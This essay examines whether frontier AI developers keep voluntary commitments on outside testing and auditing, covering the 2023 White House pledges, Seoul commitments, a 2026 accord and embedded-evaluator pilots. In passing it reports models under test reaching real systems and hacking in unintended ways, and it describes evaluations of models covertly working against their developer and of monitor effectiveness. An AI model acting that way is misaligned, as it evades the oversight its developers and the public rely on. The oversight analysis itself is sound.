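Illinois could have the same problem when its audits begin, because AI developers there will choose their own auditors and write their own safety frameworks. Common criteria would make the results easier to compare, and a convening body would be a natural choice to draft them. But the Frontier Model Forum's report, the government network's guide and AEF-1 don't specify how much evidence an auditor needs to conclude that a developer has followed its framework.

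### The limits of forums

Members decide what a forum works on. The Frontier Model Forum's founding companies planned to set up its charter, governance and funding themselves, according to *Our purpose*. The forum's report on outside assessment describes approaches "used or considered" by members. Such a report can help a new developer catch up with established ones, but members have little reason to publish a standard they don't meet.

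Public bodies also have their own priorities. NIST has renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and given it a new focus on innovation and adoption. The consortium still has six task groups on measurement and evaluation, and it has invited more organisations to join, so the change may widen participation. But members are unlikely to focus on a harm that the convening government gives little attention.

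Competition law also limits what developers can do together. Companies can usually publish a test method or agree on how to report a score without much legal risk, but discussing future products or agreeing to delay a release is riskier. If several developers found the same serious flaw and jointly postponed their models until they had fixed it, a competition authority might treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if their motive was safety. An independent evaluator could instead warn the companies separately and let each decide for itself. Governments could also issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they will allow.

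Some findings are too dangerous to share widely. NTI's working group lets participants discuss only public information and forbids them to exchange exact prompts, jailbreaks or laboratory instructions. These restrictions are sensible for a group that spans rival countries, but they prevent the method that worked in 2024, when three institutes exchanged code and logs to find out why their scores differed. If a Chinese and a British evaluator disagree about a model's knowledge of pathogens, the group can compare their published methods but can't inspect the private questions that may explain the difference. Two governments that trust each other could inspect such questions together in a secure facility, though fewer evaluators would learn from the result.

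## Whether voluntary arrangements hold

Members of a forum can agree on a good test, but they still have to run it when a launch is close and a rival is ahead. Developers have made public promises about outside testing since 2023, which is long enough to check whether they kept them.

### The 2023 pledges to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the first commitment, the companies promised red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, drawing on independent experts for every major release within the commitment's scope. In another, they agreed to encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by offering bounties.

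The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so companies had not promised outside testing for a model that only matched GPT-4. The September text set the threshold at each company's own best existing model, which covered more releases.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof. The company may still have kept its promise.

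The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The scores on particular promises are more revealing:

| Promise | Result | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% on average | Many companies made no such models and passed automatically |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 companies | Membership of a US government consortium was enough |
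| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 companies | Customers want to know this anyway |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 companies | OpenAI and Anthropic, through agreements with the US institute |

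(One passage of the paper gives 22.9% for model weights, but the company scores it lists support the 17% in its abstract.)

Companies thus did best on promises that required little of them or served their business, and worst on many of the promises that matter for outside evaluation. They may have scored low on protecting weights partly because they sensibly keep some details secret. That reason doesn't justify the low score on bounties well, because a bounty only works if outsiders know about it.

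The study can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the text better. If so, some of the highest-scoring companies had pledged to do what they were already doing. The scoring was also generous where the pledges were vaguely worded. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides evidence of abuse.

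### Seoul, and tests that came late

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their commitments on outside testing were softer. They agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing risk, which a company could do by saying that none had.

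METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks as of about a month after the deadline. All twelve had signed the commitments, ten at the summit and two later, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline they had agreed to.

Several disputes over individual models show how much the wording left open to interpretation. Before Seoul, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the UK institute pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The companies did follow through, but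 late. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute that August, and the US and UK governments ran joint tests within months.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. The company called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked the model. That may be true, but people who began using the model in March could not find out who had tested it or what they had found.

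OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's commitments, but it shows that the developer decides whether a commitment applies, much as it decides how far a model is from a danger threshold.

### Government testing in 2026

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order, which had required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order setting up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* calls this a full circle in 17 months, though the review is now voluntary on paper.

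Ten days later the government showed what it could do to a developer outside that framework. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the events ran as follows:

- The June order asked developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.
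- On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.
- Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.
- OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare's article argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. No rule required developers to get permission before selling a model, but after 12 June every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market, which gave them strong reasons to treat its requests as orders.

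Officials compelled one company and made a request of another, and two cases in a single summer are thin evidence of a settled system. But the arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because a licensing law would normally include public criteria and let a refused applicant appeal. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to do to pass or whether officials apply the same test to each company.

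Developers that submitted models for testing after mid-June may have done so willingly, but given this episode, their cooperation is poor evidence of what they would do without pressure.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September covers more than testing before release. It followed a series of incidents in which models under test had reached real systems. By then Anthropic had reported four such cases and Meta one of its own. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. (The December statement lists SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, are not among the accord's signatories.

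The text takes up about a page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
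2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is more specific than the 2023 pledges. Red-teamers can attack a model without asking how the company would notice a problem in use, which is the main question for the auditor in the third layer. The fourth layer lets the auditor bypass the managers whose work it is criticising.

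The accord does not specify who may audit, a gap that Desai and other auditors have criticised. It also sets no minimum for the controls, so an auditor could confirm that weak controls work as designed. The auditor's report goes to the board. None of the four layers requires the company to publish any of it, although Wang and colleagues had identified the lack of public verification as the main flaw in the 2023 pledges.

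The signatories disagree with the administration about what the accord means. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows that laws may follow but creates no legal duties.

### The December dates

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan lists five commitments from the White House's statement:

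| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines, when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
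| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the public learns the result |

The last commitment is the weakest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by that date. A company can meet the auditor commitment by signing a contract on December 31, and there is no deadline for finishing the work, so it could meet all five deadlines before its auditor had tested any controls.

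### Who has been hired, and on what terms

Two of the six companies had named outside evaluators before the December meeting. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have publicly named an auditor under the accord by early December.

Anthropic moved first, when Amodei promised in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe a model's training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. The money could relieve the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more reason than a non-profit to stay on good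 terms with the companies that supply the technology.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and cited the accord as one of the company's commitments. SecureBio was also working as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. Giving evaluators access does not ensure that the public learns everything they find. Anthropic made redactions to METR's November study, although METR could list the kinds of evidence it had been unable to discuss.

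OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of "employee-like access" on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four groups:

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
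| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); a test of its monitors is also planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site from early December |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the four assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which other outsiders cannot test.

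These arrangements also include safeguards. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will send its full findings to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for Apollo to explain the limits of its work.

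Contact with employees has caused the most argument. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If the logs were outside its agreed access and OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

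Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until OpenAI fired him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

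Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's promise, and the published terms support him on both points. The pilot is still a clear advance on the brief access outside groups had to GPT-5 in 2025. However, four months from the announcement is mid-March, so OpenAI's board committee would have to review compliance in January without Apollo's complete findings.

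### A legal duty that also failed

New York City has tried a law rather than a voluntary arrangement, though for a different kind of AI. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

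Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for posted audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer that ranks candidates by software but has a manager look over the list might decide the law doesn't apply. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether it is exempt, mistaken or defying the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

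Enforcement did little to clear this up. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, so the lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were complying. The department had also checked 32 employers itself and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about the law failed to reach the right office.

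The fines would not have deterred a large employer anyway. They are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

Illinois's law on frontier developers avoids the worst of these faults, because its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave companies less room to decide that they are exempt. The law also covers only a handful of companies, so journalists will notice if an audit is missing. But the Attorney General could repeat New York's second mistake by waiting for complaints.

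### When pledges have held

Government pressure has had the most visible effect. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days of a voluntary framework, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a request that it had good reason to take seriously. Such threats work only while companies believe them. Trump opposes new AI legislation and has told the companies to police themselves, so the pressure behind the accord comes largely from officials' willingness to use other powers, and from the states and the EU. Officials can also apply this pressure selectively, depending on which companies they favour or dislike.

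**Publicity** helps when a promise is specific enough for outsiders to see that a company has broken it. Critics could compare Altman's phrase "employee-like access" with Transluce's contract, and OpenAI had to answer them. The 2023 promise to "advance privacy" was too vague for such a comparison. Outsiders could also count how many companies met the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks, and eight missed it. Public pressure is much stronger when evaluators can publish what a developer refused them, because outsiders would not otherwise know about the refusal.

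Rivalry between developers can have the same effect. Altman made his pledge after Anthropic made its own, while the Hugging Face attack was in the news. A better test will be whether OpenAI deepens its pilot in 2027, when the attack and the comparison with Anthropic may get less attention.

Buyers have influenced what companies disclose. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored reported what their models could do, because buyers need to know that before they purchase. Far fewer gave evidence of protecting their model weights, which a customer can't see and may not think to ask about. There is little sign yet that business customers will refuse a frontier model that hasn't had an outside audit.

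Insurers have begun to reward certification of AI agents, but no frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted an outside audit because an insurer demanded it.
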